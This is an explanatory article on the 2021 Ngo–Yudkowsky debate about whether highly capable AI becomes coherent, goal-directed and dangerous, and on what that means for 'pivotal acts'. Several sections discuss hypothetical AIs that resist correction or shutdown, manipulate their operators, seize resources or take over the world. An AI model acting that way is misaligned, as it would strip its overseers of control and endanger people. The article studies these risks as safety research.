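# Does intelligence converge on coherent, utility-maximising agency? The dispute and its bearing on pivotal acts

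## What coherence, utility and pivotal acts mean

Researchers who work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about what a very capable mind has to be like. Some hold that a mind able to solve sufficiently hard problems will be coherent: its actions will not work against each other, judged by its own preferences, and it will choose at least roughly as the ideal decision-maker in economics textbooks does. Others answer that humans are intelligent without coming close to that ideal, and that a machine could understand the world better than humans do while pursuing goals less than they do. This matters because some of the people who expect powerful AI to be lethal by default think that somebody will have to use an early powerful system to stop everyone else from building a worse one. If any system strong enough for that job also coherently pursues its own ends, using it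 carries much the same danger as the system it is meant to prevent.

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in September 2021, in typed conversations on the chat platform Discord. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which set up the channels, and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares moderated. Yudkowsky opened by saying that he thinks alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend, is extremely difficult. Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic, or at least not confident that humanity would face the hardest version of the problem. The first two sessions, on 5 and 8 September, ran for several hours each, and the last part of the second is headed "Coherence and pivotal acts". The logs, which the editors published almost uncut, began the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, a series that ends with a discussion between Yudkowsky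 and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher.

Both men were thinking aloud, and they had in mind the AI systems of 2021, chiefly the language model GPT-3 and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to report any single point as his main idea, because he had spent his time on whichever points the other person got stuck on. He also repeatedly corrected summaries that changed "by default" to "always".

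### Preference, utility and expected utility

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options. It prefers one option to another if it ranks that option higher, and it is indifferent if it ranks the two exactly equal. An option's outcome is usually uncertain, so the philosophical study *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes final outcomes from prospects. A final outcome is a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. A prospect, or gamble, assigns probabilities to final outcomes. A lottery ticket is an example of a prospect.

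A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and the numbers represent which outcomes the agent prefers and by how much. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a gamble X whose outcomes o₁, o₂, … have probabilities p₁, p₂, …,

EU(X) = p₁ · u(o₁) + p₂ · u(o₂) + …

An expected utility maximiser picks the option for which this sum is largest.

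Suppose a traveller could spend a week by the sea, in a city or at home, with utilities of 10, 6 and 0 respectively. She must choose between two gambles. The first gives her an even chance of the sea or home, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The second gives her a 90% chance of the city and a 10% chance of home, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4. She takes the second gamble, even though she most wants the sea. If the city's utility were only 5, the second gamble would have an expected utility of 4.5 and she would take the first.

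The numbers only represent the traveller's choices. If we multiply all three utilities by ten and add twenty, they become 120, 80 and 20. The gambles then score 70 and 74, and the traveller chooses as before. So a utility of 10 is not an amount of pleasure. A utility function can also rank outcomes that have nothing to do with the agent's own comfort, such as other people's health or how many paperclips exist.

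### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Nobody supposes that a real traveller carries such numbers about with her. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to start from preferences alone and derive the numbers from them, provided that the preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
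- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and likewise for any other odds. The chance of C is common to both gambles and makes no difference.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. No outcome is so wonderful or so terrible that a small enough probability cannot offset it.

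Under the theorem, any agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms has a utility function such that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is why the traveller's numbers could be stretched and shifted. Conversely, an agent whose preferences break any one of the axioms has no such function.

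The traveller's choices show how the proof works. Continuity implies that she is indifferent between the city for certain and some gamble between the sea and home. Suppose that gamble gives a 60% chance of the sea. The city then has a utility of 0.6, on a scale where home is 0 and the sea is 1. Independence lets her replace the city in any gamble with this 60% equivalent, so a 90% chance of the city becomes a 54% chance of the sea. The rival gamble offers a 50% chance of the sea. Both gambles now involve only the sea and home, so she takes the one with the higher chance of the sea. Her 54% and 50% are the earlier 5.4 and 5 on another scale. Completeness and transitivity ensure that all her gambles fall into one ranking.

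*Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example of preferences that no such numbers fit. A coffee drinker prefers the sweeter of two cups if she can taste the difference, and the one with less sugar if she can't. She can taste a difference of two lumps, but not of one. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. A utility function would have to give the one-lump cup a higher number than the three-lump cup and also a lower one, which is impossible.

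The theorem is conditional on its axioms. It doesn't establish whether any actual mind satisfies them, or whether a mind that violates them is making a mistake. Philosophers who think it is a mistake rely largely on money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

### Three meanings of "utility maximiser"

Someone who calls an AI a utility maximiser may be claiming that a utility function describes its choices, that it contains a utility function and computes with it, or that it pursues far-reaching goals in the world. One of these claims can easily be true without the others, though arguments about AI often treat them as the same.

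Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result supports only the claim about description. An observer can predict a thermostat very well by describing it as preferring 20 degrees to 18, though nothing inside the device ranks anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method of prediction the intentional stance. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, grants that talk of goals doesn't suit calculators and compilers, but finds Dennett's stance increasingly useful for AI agents. Levine also treats agency as a matter of degree, and gives the thermostat and the chess engine as examples.

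A traditional chess engine computes with something like utilities. It scores each position, searches through possible lines of play, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. People hardly ever choose like that, and Yudkowsky's claim does not require them to. On 8 September Ngo asked him how much depends on an agent's reasoning explicitly about utility functions. Yudkowsky replied that explicit reflection is one possible later stage, and that it is preceded by the pressure of tasks hard enough that the different parts of a mind have to work well together. When they resumed, Yudkowsky said that he sees expected utility whenever something attaches relative weights to possible courses of events and uses those weights to plan, and that he did not mean a person putting spoken numbers on outcomes. On this reading, a utility function need not be a formula stored in the machine,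 but it is still more than an observer's description, because the weights are supposed to determine how the system divides limited resources among conflicting plans.

The chess engine's scores cover only the board, however much it calculates. Having far-reaching goals is a separate matter. Ngo calls a mind "agentic" if, roughly, it has large-scale motivations and can pursue them over long periods. A politician who spends thirty years on one reform is agentic in this sense, even if she has never assigned a number to an outcome and her preferences often violate the axioms.

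These distinctions limit what any one finding can establish. Finding that the choices of capable AI systems fit a utility function would not show that those systems aim to reshape the world. Researchers might also find no stored utilities inside a neural network whose choices are perfectly consistent.

### Ideal and approximate coherence

In the formal sense, an agent is coherent if it chooses as an expected utility maximiser would. No physical mind could meet that standard for outcomes in the world at large, because it would need a settled ranking of every pair of gambles, including gambles over outcomes it had never thought about, and would have to follow that ranking without error.

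Yudkowsky described the coherence of a limited mind as "an imperfect bounded shadow of a higher unbounded structure". The ideal he had in mind is utility, which a limited mind can approximate. In his example, someone trades five apples for an item on Monday, swaps the item for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swaps the oranges for four apples, ending up one apple short. A mind that has learned to avoid such losses has moved closer to the ideal, even if nobody gave it a utility function and it still makes other mistakes. He compared this to arithmetic, where a person can get the right answer to a long calculation without any mechanism in their head that checks each line against every number.

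An approximately coherent agent may slip rarely or often, and its slips may do it little harm or a lot. It may also be consistent about some things and inconsistent about others. A bookkeeper, for example, may keep exact accounts but be unable to decide where to live. "Approximately coherent" is therefore vague unless we specify which choices it covers and how large the errors are. Much of the dispute is about how close the approximation has to be.

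Coherence is also different from competence. The axioms concern how an agent's preferences fit together, and an agent can satisfy them while holding false beliefs or being too weak to get much of what it prefers. The existence of simple, coherent and quite stupid systems therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics, which is about whether great capability implies coherence.

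### Pivotal acts and the two positions

A pivotal act is an action, done with the first powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from destroying the world with a later one. Yudkowsky argued that one is needed because knowledge of how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, will spread. Once AGI exists and can scale to dangerous levels, he expected at best three months to two years in which only a few actors have it and can choose to hold back. After that, too many would have it for restraint to last. Somebody would have to act within that period, and would have to use the AGI, because he knew of no sufficient act that humans could perform unaided. If there were one, people could do it now. His usual example of the power required is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, though he said explicitly that this was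 not a plan. Ngo remarked that Yudkowsky's framing "builds in doom by default", but agreed to argue within it.

Yudkowsky thinks a mind that can do things as hard as a pivotal act will be strongly consequentialist, meaning that it selects actions for their outcomes (a claim about how the mind works, unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name). He argues that its plans will work because their parts work towards the same outcomes, which means they approximate expected utility maximisation. He expects foreseeable training methods to produce such minds by default, but grants that someone with a much deeper understanding of minds could build exceptions. Ngo thinks it plausible that AIs will become much more intelligent than humans, in the sense of understanding the world, while being much less agentic, because developers will train them very differently from the way evolution shaped people.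 He cares most about the earliest systems above human level, which he expects may depart from the consequentialist ideal in many ways, as humans do. He described his position as a broad range of possibilities in which Yudkowsky is wrong about consequentialism, and did not claim to know which of them would come true. Soares, who moderated their discussion, suggested that a key point of disagreement was whether "non-scary cognition" could be enough to end the period of acute risk. If it could not, he asked whether there might be a fairly long period before AI becomes scary, in which researchers could learn from existing systems how to align scary ones.

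## Yudkowsky's case that hard tasks require coherent agency

An obvious, hopeful answer to Soares's question about "non-scary cognition" is to build a system that is superb at engineering or biology and indifferent to everything else. Yudkowsky doubts that the methods likely to come first will produce such a system. He never laid out his reasons as a single argument, but gave them over two long sessions as Ngo's questions prompted them. Some are clearest in notes that Soares wrote afterwards.

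Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly as follows. A plan that reliably brings about a difficult outcome is dangerous, whatever produced it. Minds succeed only to the extent that their parts together carry out a search for outcomes. When a problem contains many subproblems, training will find one general way of solving them before it finds a separate trick for each. A mind under enough pressure to do difficult things stops working against itself, which brings it closer to maximising expected utility.

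### A plan selected for where it ends

In the first session, Yudkowsky described the problems he had in mind in deliberately abstract terms. An agent can put various inputs into the world, such as a string of text, a drawing or a series of muscle movements. The world turns each input x into a result, and a scoring function rates the result. Solving the problem means finding an input for which

score(result(x))

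is high. For an engineer, x might be the drawings for a bridge, the result a bridge that stands or falls, and the score its strength for the money.

This description does not mention a mind. To emphasise this, Yudkowsky asks people to picture a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI that pursues as many paperclips as possible, as a malfunctioning time machine. The machine has no thoughts or wishes. It just emits outputs that will lead to more paperclips later, and if killing the people beside it would do that, it emits outputs that kill them. The idea grew out of his unpublished story about time travel in a universe that has to stay consistent, where the time loop kills the people who built the machine because they would otherwise have kept the loop from closing. He thinks the danger lies in the link between the outputs and the paperclips, which he calls "a fact about reality, not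 a fact about paperclip maximizers".

A real superintelligence would be weaker than the time machine, which could in effect buy winning lottery tickets. An AI could not do that without rigging the lottery. Yudkowsky still finds the comparison useful, because people tend to imagine an AI overlooking strategies the way a character in a story does. He says that if we can see a way for a strong AI to get a certain number of paperclips, we should expect it to get at least that many.

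Ngo wondered why a planning system couldn't be as unconcerned with outcomes as the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan is a path through time, and that a good plan leads to a particular outcome far more often than random twitching would.

Soares's notes illustrate this with a plan for founding a technology company. Suppose almost anyone who follows the plan ends up rich, whatever competitors do and however the market moves. The plan must contain ways of noticing and getting around obstacles, perhaps including very good methods for finding rivals' psychological weak points. Those methods are powerful whether the plan was written by an agent, a time machine or something nobody would call a mind, and they would also work for someone with different aims.

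Yudkowsky argues that how dangerous a plan is depends on how hard it was to find. He remarked that he could write a one-line program that prints an instruction to Ngo to save the world, and that program would be entirely safe but useless. A plan that people could not have come up with themselves is more dangerous, because whatever found it had to understand a great deal about the world and steer accurately through it.

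This much is close to true by definition, since reliable success in a changing environment requires correcting course. But it is a claim about plans, and a plan can aim at an outcome without its author being disposed to pursue anything once the plan is finished. Ngo gave the example of a system that plans only for hypothetical situations, and Yudkowsky conceded that it might be somewhat safer. To argue from dangerous plans to dangerous minds, Yudkowsky needs to explain how minds come to produce good plans.

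### Cats, people and fragments of consequentialism

Yudkowsky thinks that real minds are consequentialist in parts. For example, a person finds food even when put in very different environments. Since the result stays the same when the starting conditions change, something in her must in effect be searching for movements that end in food, whatever else it does.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about where this search takes place in a cat. Ngo suggested that most of the consequentialism lay between the part of the brain that recognises the mouse and the part that moves the limbs. Yudkowsky thought it was more spread out. A cat that fails to catch a mouse may undergo small changes all over its brain. Next time, it may just look up the altered patterns, without weighing any alternatives. The patterns all favour catching the mouse because earlier successes and failures shaped them, and because evolution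 had already built a brain that learns in this way. Someone who inspected the cat neuron by neuron might find no consequentialism, but would be wrong to conclude that the cat had none. People also search explicitly, by imagining plans and comparing them, which Yudkowsky gives as part of the reason that humans have spaceships and cats do not.

Yudkowsky draws an analogy with thermodynamics. Its laws apply to a real engine even if the engine looks nothing like the idealised one in a physics textbook. In the same way, he argues, a mind that contains no utility function gets things done only to the extent that its workings approximate ideal utility maximisation.

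Soares thinks successful plans are tied to consequentialism as closely as a map's accuracy is tied to evidence. Someone drawing a map of a maze will get it right only to the extent that the walls they see determine the walls they draw. They may add an imaginary wall for political reasons or skip a dark corner for lack of time, but whatever accuracy the map has comes from the part of their work that responded to evidence.

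Half a map may be enough to get through the maze. Even if all of a mind's success comes from its consequentialist fragments, a given task may not need many of them, and they may not extend beyond the task. Humans are the obvious test case, since they reached the Moon with very incoherent preferences. Yudkowsky replies that humans are "broken things" and that their oddities already begin to subside among the most brilliant of them.

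### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo asked why we should expect training to find strong general planners when many different minds might score highly. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how hard one optimises, since plenty of trained systems are not such planners. He expects them to appear eventually because some problems require solving many subproblems. He argued that the easy way to solve all the subproblems is to use patterns that overlap and fit together, and that many search methods will find such patterns before they find a separate solution for each subproblem.

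Yudkowsky had given a supporting argument three days earlier, when he asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. Even a simple goal calls for complicated behaviour if the world is complicated. A rulebook needs a vast number of instructions of the form "if you observe this, do that" to cover the complications in advance. A mind that models its surroundings and searches for actions can work them out as they come up. Ngo agreed with this explanation of why consequentialism is valuable. It is among the better-supported parts of the case, and it doesn't depend on any theorem about utility. General search is far more compact than a rulebook, which is a practical reason to expect training to arrive at it.

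Yudkowsky argues that training a system for one ability also gives it closely related ones. In his best-known comparison, developers train a system until it drives red cars very well. What it has learned about steering and braking will also let it drive blue cars. The developers could try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't make it unable to drive them just by leaving them out of the training. Yudkowsky says the same would hold for any plausible method of optimisation, including gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to a network's internal numbers to improve its score.

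The red car stands for a job that an AI's makers want done, such as designing molecular-scale machines. The blue car stands for something they don't want, such as manipulating the people in charge. Yudkowsky worries that a system able to do the job will also be able to manipulate people if its reasoning ever leads it to try. He does not claim that the job requires manipulation, and the system may never attempt it.

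Paint makes no difference to driving, however, so the comparison with red and blue cars assumes what needs to be shown, that outwitting people is very close to engineering. Yudkowsky's evidence comes mostly from human evolution. Our ancestors gained an advantage from things like chipping flint handaxes and scheming against one another, and people with the same genes later built nuclear power plants, which had never helped anyone's ancestors to reproduce. Other animals would presumably benefit from iron claws, but none has evolved a narrow talent for smelting. The human brain has regions for vision and for coordinating movement, but none for designing cars.

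He also drew on an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training in many fields. GPT-3 had a simpler architecture than the kind Yudkowsky had defended in that debate, and it generalised more widely.

Ngo read the same evidence differently. Genes can carry very little knowledge, so every child has to learn most of what its parents knew from scratch. That pushes evolution towards general learners, but a neural network faces no such bottleneck. Evolution also shaped humans in settings where they had to survive all day and compete for power, whereas a network might be trained on mathematics. GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks while hardly being agentic at all, which suggested to Ngo that a system can reason without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 worked by memorising an enormous number of shallow patterns, and he suspected that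 adding more layers would not be enough to turn such a system into AGI. Soares expected the same, but admitted in the same month that he had already been surprised by how much shallow patterns could do.

Yudkowsky also made an argument meant to persuade even people who didn't share his understanding of minds. He said that someone who doesn't know what two abilities have in common will predictably think them more separable than they are. Ngo pointed out an opposite bias, which is that we tend to lump our abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that anything able to see could also hear. Ignorance of the mechanisms therefore gives no clear reason to lean either way, and how closely two abilities are linked has to be established case by case.

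### Plans like lasers

Yudkowsky thinks the pressure of hard tasks also makes a mind coherent. In his view, minds can become coherent in many ways, but they all arrive at the same kind of coherence. He allows for exceptions where rival theories of rational choice each seem consistent by their own standards.

Yudkowsky compares a coherent mind to a laser. A light bulb sends light out in every direction, with the waves out of step. In a laser, each photon prompts others to travel the same way in step with it, so a modest amount of power can cut metal. The beam arises from these local interactions, without central control. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful mind forms similarly. Each time training removes a small inconsistency, such as the fruit trades that left somebody an apple short, one part of the mind fits better with the parts around it, and eventually they all work in the same direction. His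 simplest example of coherence is a cat crossing a room without tripping over itself.

Soares applied the image to plans. He said that GPT-3 could not have produced a detailed plan for saving the world, and that a plan forced out of a similar language model would have ignored circumstances, called for impossible actions and included steps that worked against each other. In a plan that works, the steps help one another. If they never undo one another the way the trades in fruit did, they fit together as if one set of preferences governed them. Yudkowsky says that a dozen mathematical results, which he calls "spotlights", all point at utility, and that people who have looked for an alternative structure haven't found one. The best known are the money-pump arguments.

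Soares stresses that the theorems do not determine which way the laser points. If a plan is clever enough to force history into a narrow range of outcomes, he would be fairly confident that its parts work together, but not at all confident about what they work towards. He adds that a beam that can refocus in fog and correct itself when it hits a mirror will also tend to stay on target when its operators try to scatter it. Yudkowsky thinks this is why powerful planning naturally tends to work against corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down.

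The laser analogy describes a good plan well and explains why clumsy plans fail. It is less useful for describing the mind that produced the plan. A consulting firm can write an excellent, coherent strategy for one client and an equally good one for that client's main rival, without having a stake in either outcome. To show that a capable AI would be unlike the consultants, Yudkowsky needs the earlier claim about what training finds.

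### True by default

Yudkowsky's claim concerns the first systems to come out of something like present methods. He insisted on the words "by default" because he was not trying to prove that safe AI is impossible. When Ngo wrote that an AI able to solve such problems "will need to be able to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected to the wording: "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." He says that people could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5 if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

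He also thinks some kinds of work are safer than others. A shallow system with a very wide memory and a very deep search might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. If a machine-checkable proof could somehow save the world, he would regard that as the obvious line of research. Science worries him more because a scientist forms hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment means searching for a set-up with particular consequences. Even so, he thinks an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be significantly less dangerous.

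He could imagine an AI that designs molecular machines much as a beaver builds dams, with a set of specialised skills and no general ability to learn. He called something like this one of the more plausible "miracles" that one could specify in advance. In their next conversation, Ngo asked him how likely a miracle of any kind was to save humanity. He said less than 10%, largely because he thought people were too unprepared to take advantage of one.

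With these qualifications, the case is a forecast about how training will go. A single impressive narrow system would not refute it, since Yudkowsky already grants that such systems exist. A theorem about ideal agents cannot establish it either, because it doesn't determine which minds gradient descent will reach first.

### All the plans that would cure cancer

Other readers of the dialogue also found the argument hard to grasp. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, by the blogger Raemon, recounts a partly fictionalised conversation in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth offers a version of the argument that leaves out agents.

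Wentworth imagines ranking every possible plan for curing cancer by how likely it is to work. Most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything. They also involve consequentialism, because searching for actions that lead to a goal is a simple and effective way to reach it. Consequentialism takes few bits to specify, whereas human values are complicated and take many. Roughly one plan in 2ᵏ will happen to meet a requirement that takes k bits to state, so a 20-bit requirement rules out all but about one plan in a million. Most plans that would cure cancer would therefore probably involve gaining resources in ways that people would hate.

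On this view, the hard part is picking a good plan from the list, even if the AI is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. The operators could read each plan before acting on it, but they might not recognise a harmful one, and they might have to read an enormous number to find one that was both effective and harmless. Training the oracle to propose only reasonable-looking plans could make the bad ones harder to recognise.

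In a comment on the post, Ngo proposed replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster, through proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it is clearly wrong about chess, since existing programs beat grandmasters without seeking power, while Ngo was willing to grant it for the galaxy. Something other than the structure must therefore determine which tasks are dangerous. One reader suggested that danger depends on a task's difficulty and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo found that reasonable but asked why danger should begin at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. He wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do a given task would be. A highly agentic AI would behave badly if given almost any task, so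 we learn little about this from the fact that it would behave badly on a particular one.

Ngo's objection is strong against this version. The list also describes the available plans better than it describes training, which does not pick at random from the plans that work. If developers reward an AI for thousands of plans that people like, the plans it goes on to produce are hardly a random sample. They may be worse in some hidden way, as Raemon feared, but counting plans can't show whether they are.

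Soares, in a comment under the same post, gave a better reason for drawing a line. He argued that the real world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a complete plan in advance. In a series of biological experiments, for example, every result calls for a different next step, and a surprising one may force the biologist to rethink her concepts. A document that covered every possibility would be impossibly long. The practical solution is to include something that can think about the results as they arrive, which is why Soares called reasoners "a way of compressing plans".

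If we ask an oracle for a plan to do something sufficiently hard, it may find nothing or run out of memory. It may also return a plan that tells us to run a reasoning system, or give us one step at a time and ask us to report what happens. Once a system is reasoning as events unfold, its aims matter, whether it is the system the plan tells us to run or the oracle itself. Soares noted that even chess is too complicated to play from a list of moves written before the game. He allowed that vast amounts of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer without such a reasoner, but he knew of no pivotal act that looked that easy.

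This argument places the danger at the point where planning in advance fails, which is more informative than a general appeal to difficulty. But it doesn't show that a reasoner consulted at every step must have aims beyond the current question.

### From coherence to wanting

Soares restated the case in terms of wanting after the dialogues and before the book that he and Yudkowsky published in 2025. His post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* observes that the AI systems of the time were bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects or a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing, and that they showed little that looked like desire. Soares claims that these are "more-or-less the same fact". By wanting, he means that a system keeps turning back towards some target whatever obstacles it meets, and he thinks that an AI can hardly succeed at long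 tasks in a surprising world without doing this. He adds that the AI need not want what its makers trained it to achieve. Early humans would have looked to an alien observer as if they were trying to spread their genes, but their descendants invented birth control.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the argument uses "want" in two different senses. Suppose a language model, when asked how to get X, suggests good strategies that adapt to obstacles. By Soares's definition, the model wants X once it is connected to some means of acting. But if the user asks about Y instead, it will "want" Y. Arguments that AI is dangerous rely on wants that people can neither control nor test for, and a system can meet Soares's definition without having wants of that kind. Christiano did expect AI systems to end up wanting something, probably reward, but he disagreed that competence at long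 tasks would show this.

A defender of Soares replied that it matters which system one considers. The language model alone may have no worrying wants, but a larger program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and acts on the answer might, and developers who want efficient results will keep giving that program more freedom to clear obstacles for itself. This reply is reasonable and fits Yudkowsky's view that the work being done matters more than the mechanism that does it. But the defender thereby concedes that the most capable component could remain a tool, in which case much would depend on who writes the surrounding program and what they ask it to do.

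Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to a general readership in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Resources for Chapter 3*, the online supplement to the chapter "Learning to Want", opens with the claim that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to cause the AIs to want things". Wanting is again defined by behaviour. The AI will reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes, anticipate obstacles and stay driven, whether or not it has anything like human feelings. This summary doesn't mention utility or theorems, and "tend to" keeps the earlier qualification that the claim holds by default.

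The supplement also explains why good behaviour today doesn't reassure them. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* points out that people can now have hundreds of offspring by donating sperm or eggs, but don't queue to donate as they do for a new video game. Evolution selected for reproduction but produced creatures whose priorities are only related to it. Likewise, a chatbot may treat most users well while the mechanisms behind its behaviour would lead somewhere else if it became superintelligent. Soares used the same analogy on the podcast Clearer Thinking when the host asked why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give people hope.

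Some readers did not accept the inference from behaviour to wants. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review on a computer science blog, does not doubt that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions the earlier step of reasoning about AI as though it had agency and preferences. If the complaint is that computers have no feelings, the book already concedes this. Christiano's objection is harder to answer because he accepts the behavioural definition of wanting and asks why the resulting wants should persist when the instructions change.

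### The appeal to a deep theory

Yudkowsky gives real arguments that working plans must correct course and that general search is more compact than a rulebook, and Ngo largely accepted both. His argument is weaker on whether different skills are as closely related as driving red cars and driving blue cars. He answered "Perhaps, but not by default" to the question of whether an AI could be superhuman at designing molecular machines but not at manipulating people. He then asked himself, "Can I explain how I know that? I'm really not sure I can".

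Yudkowsky attributes the difficulty to listeners learning one example and failing to recognise the same structure in the next. He compares them to students whom the physicist Richard Feynman met in Brazil, who had learned in class how reflection polarises light but had not realised that this applied to sunlight on water. Yudkowsky believes that people would need exercises to see consequentialism in the same way, but he doesn't know which exercises to set. The closest he came to suggesting one was to take a few dozen agents whose choices don't fit expected utility and work out how to extract money from each. This may be a fair account of how expertise feels, but it gives anyone who lacks the intuition no way to check whether it is right.

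Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky was trusting a single high-level abstraction too much, as he had with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable. Yudkowsky's early writing had concentrated on this process, but deep learning then produced powerful systems without it. In their next conversation, Yudkowsky said that his argument had been sound but that something else had happened first. Ngo thought this was too easy an excuse, because the forecast had depended on the unstated assumption that nothing would make the abstraction less relevant. The forecast about consequentialism depends on the same assumption.

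Ngo then asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. If it was as deep as Yudkowsky claimed, it ought to have explained things in unexpected areas, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem (which explains why sums of many independent random quantities tend to follow a bell curve). Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme, in which creatures shaped for running around the savanna went to the Moon. He said the theory also predicts that people want and expect some things more than others, and that somebody who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that prevents them from making it. Ngo objected that all of this was known beforehand. Clever people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits facts they already knew, and testing predictions made in advance is the best protection against that.

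Yudkowsky would have liked such predictions too, but he did not think their absence was a reason to stop reasoning. He argued that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that anyone who sets the theory aside will end up relying on another one without admitting it. He did not claim the certainty of physics. If this were thermodynamics, he said, he could end the debate by telling people that they were trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

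Both men have a point, but they are defending claims of different strength. It is safe to assume that people have stronger and weaker desires and act on them. That assumption doesn't undermine Ngo's position, because an erratic, narrow or short-sighted AI would fit it too. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires the stronger claim that training on hard enough tasks will by default produce a mind that searches for outcomes in general. Apollo supports that claim, but it is a single case, and evolution produced the minds behind it by a process that differs from gradient descent in ways both men acknowledged.

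When Ngo questioned him, Yudkowsky made one prediction that others could check. He said that if developers train a large neural network until it solves many novel problems, it will by default come to plan with roughly the kind of weighting he equates with expected utility.

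## The case that intelligence does not bring coherence

In his first discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that a system that learned mainly by making predictions would lack much of the mental machinery people use to act on what they want. Understanding and agency go together in humans, but Ngo thought this might be due to how humans evolved rather than to what intelligence is.

### Skills without the habit of using them

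Ngo defined consequentialism as problem-solving skill plus the use of that skill to choose actions that achieve goals. An AI that plans only for hypothetical situations has the skill but doesn't choose its answers to achieve any goal, so Ngo would say that it does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist.

Yudkowsky thought this difference was real but small. If we describe our actual situation to the same AI and connect its answers to something that carries them out, we get the dangerous system we were trying to avoid, without any change to the AI's psychology. He put the difference at "one line of outer shell command", meaning a single typed instruction, and he is probably right about that. But somebody still has to type the instruction, so his reply doesn't refute Ngo's claim that the skill can exist without the habit of using it. This is less reassuring if many people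 have a copy of the AI.

Ngo also thought that some kinds of work need less agency than others. A chief executive needs motivation, a long memory, consistency over long periods and the ability to monitor her own thinking. Mathematics, he thought, is much closer to pattern recognition. Yudkowsky objected that human mathematicians pursue many goals, because they prove small theorems on the way to big ones. But he granted that a separate search program could supply the direction, as one does in the game-playing system AlphaZero, and that a superhuman theorem prover would plausibly be much easier to build without agency than with it.

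Ngo then asked how capable an AI could become before it decided to take over the world, if it had only learned to answer questions and understand the world. Yudkowsky usually treats the gap between a village idiot and Einstein as tiny, but here he thought it mattered. An AI at the village idiot's level that had trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo replied that evolution had done very little to adapt human brains to science, so it should be significantly easier to build an Einstein of science than an Einstein of conquest. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but expected Ngo to exaggerate the difference.

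*The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI, agrees with Ngo about the brain: humans are very far from optimal at basic scientific skills such as mental arithmetic, and evolution did not optimise them for such work. If human scientific ability is a by-product, a process that optimised for it directly could plausibly produce more of it with less of other human traits.

### The pressures that made people agentic

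Ngo traced human agency to the struggle to survive, competition for power, and the limited knowledge that genes can carry. None of these pressures applies automatically to a neural network. He suggested that humans want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, like taking over a tribe.

The genomic bottleneck is the limit on how much information genes can carry. Ngo argued that if it had been looser, individual humans would have been significantly worse at novel tasks, because they could have relied more on inherited knowledge. The tight bottleneck gave us minds that can start with almost no inherited knowledge and learn to pursue whatever goals their surroundings call for.

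Yudkowsky accepted most of this. He called it "indisputable" that the bottleneck had made humans more agentic in Ngo's sense, and he agreed about the struggle to survive. He disagreed about the wish for power. In a later comment he said men may try to take over the world for reasons unrelated to intelligence, but that sufficiently smart men and women both arrive at the same reasoning for trying to influence it. He also warned that removing five causes of a disaster doesn't help much if two others remain that are much harder to remove.

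A mind has a reason to seek power only if it already wants something large, even though it needs no tribal instinct to see that power is useful. Ngo suggested that human wants come from emotions and reward signals that evolution built in, and that without them we would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. Yudkowsky replied by discussing what one could do with pure pattern recognition, but did not say where the missing wants would come from.

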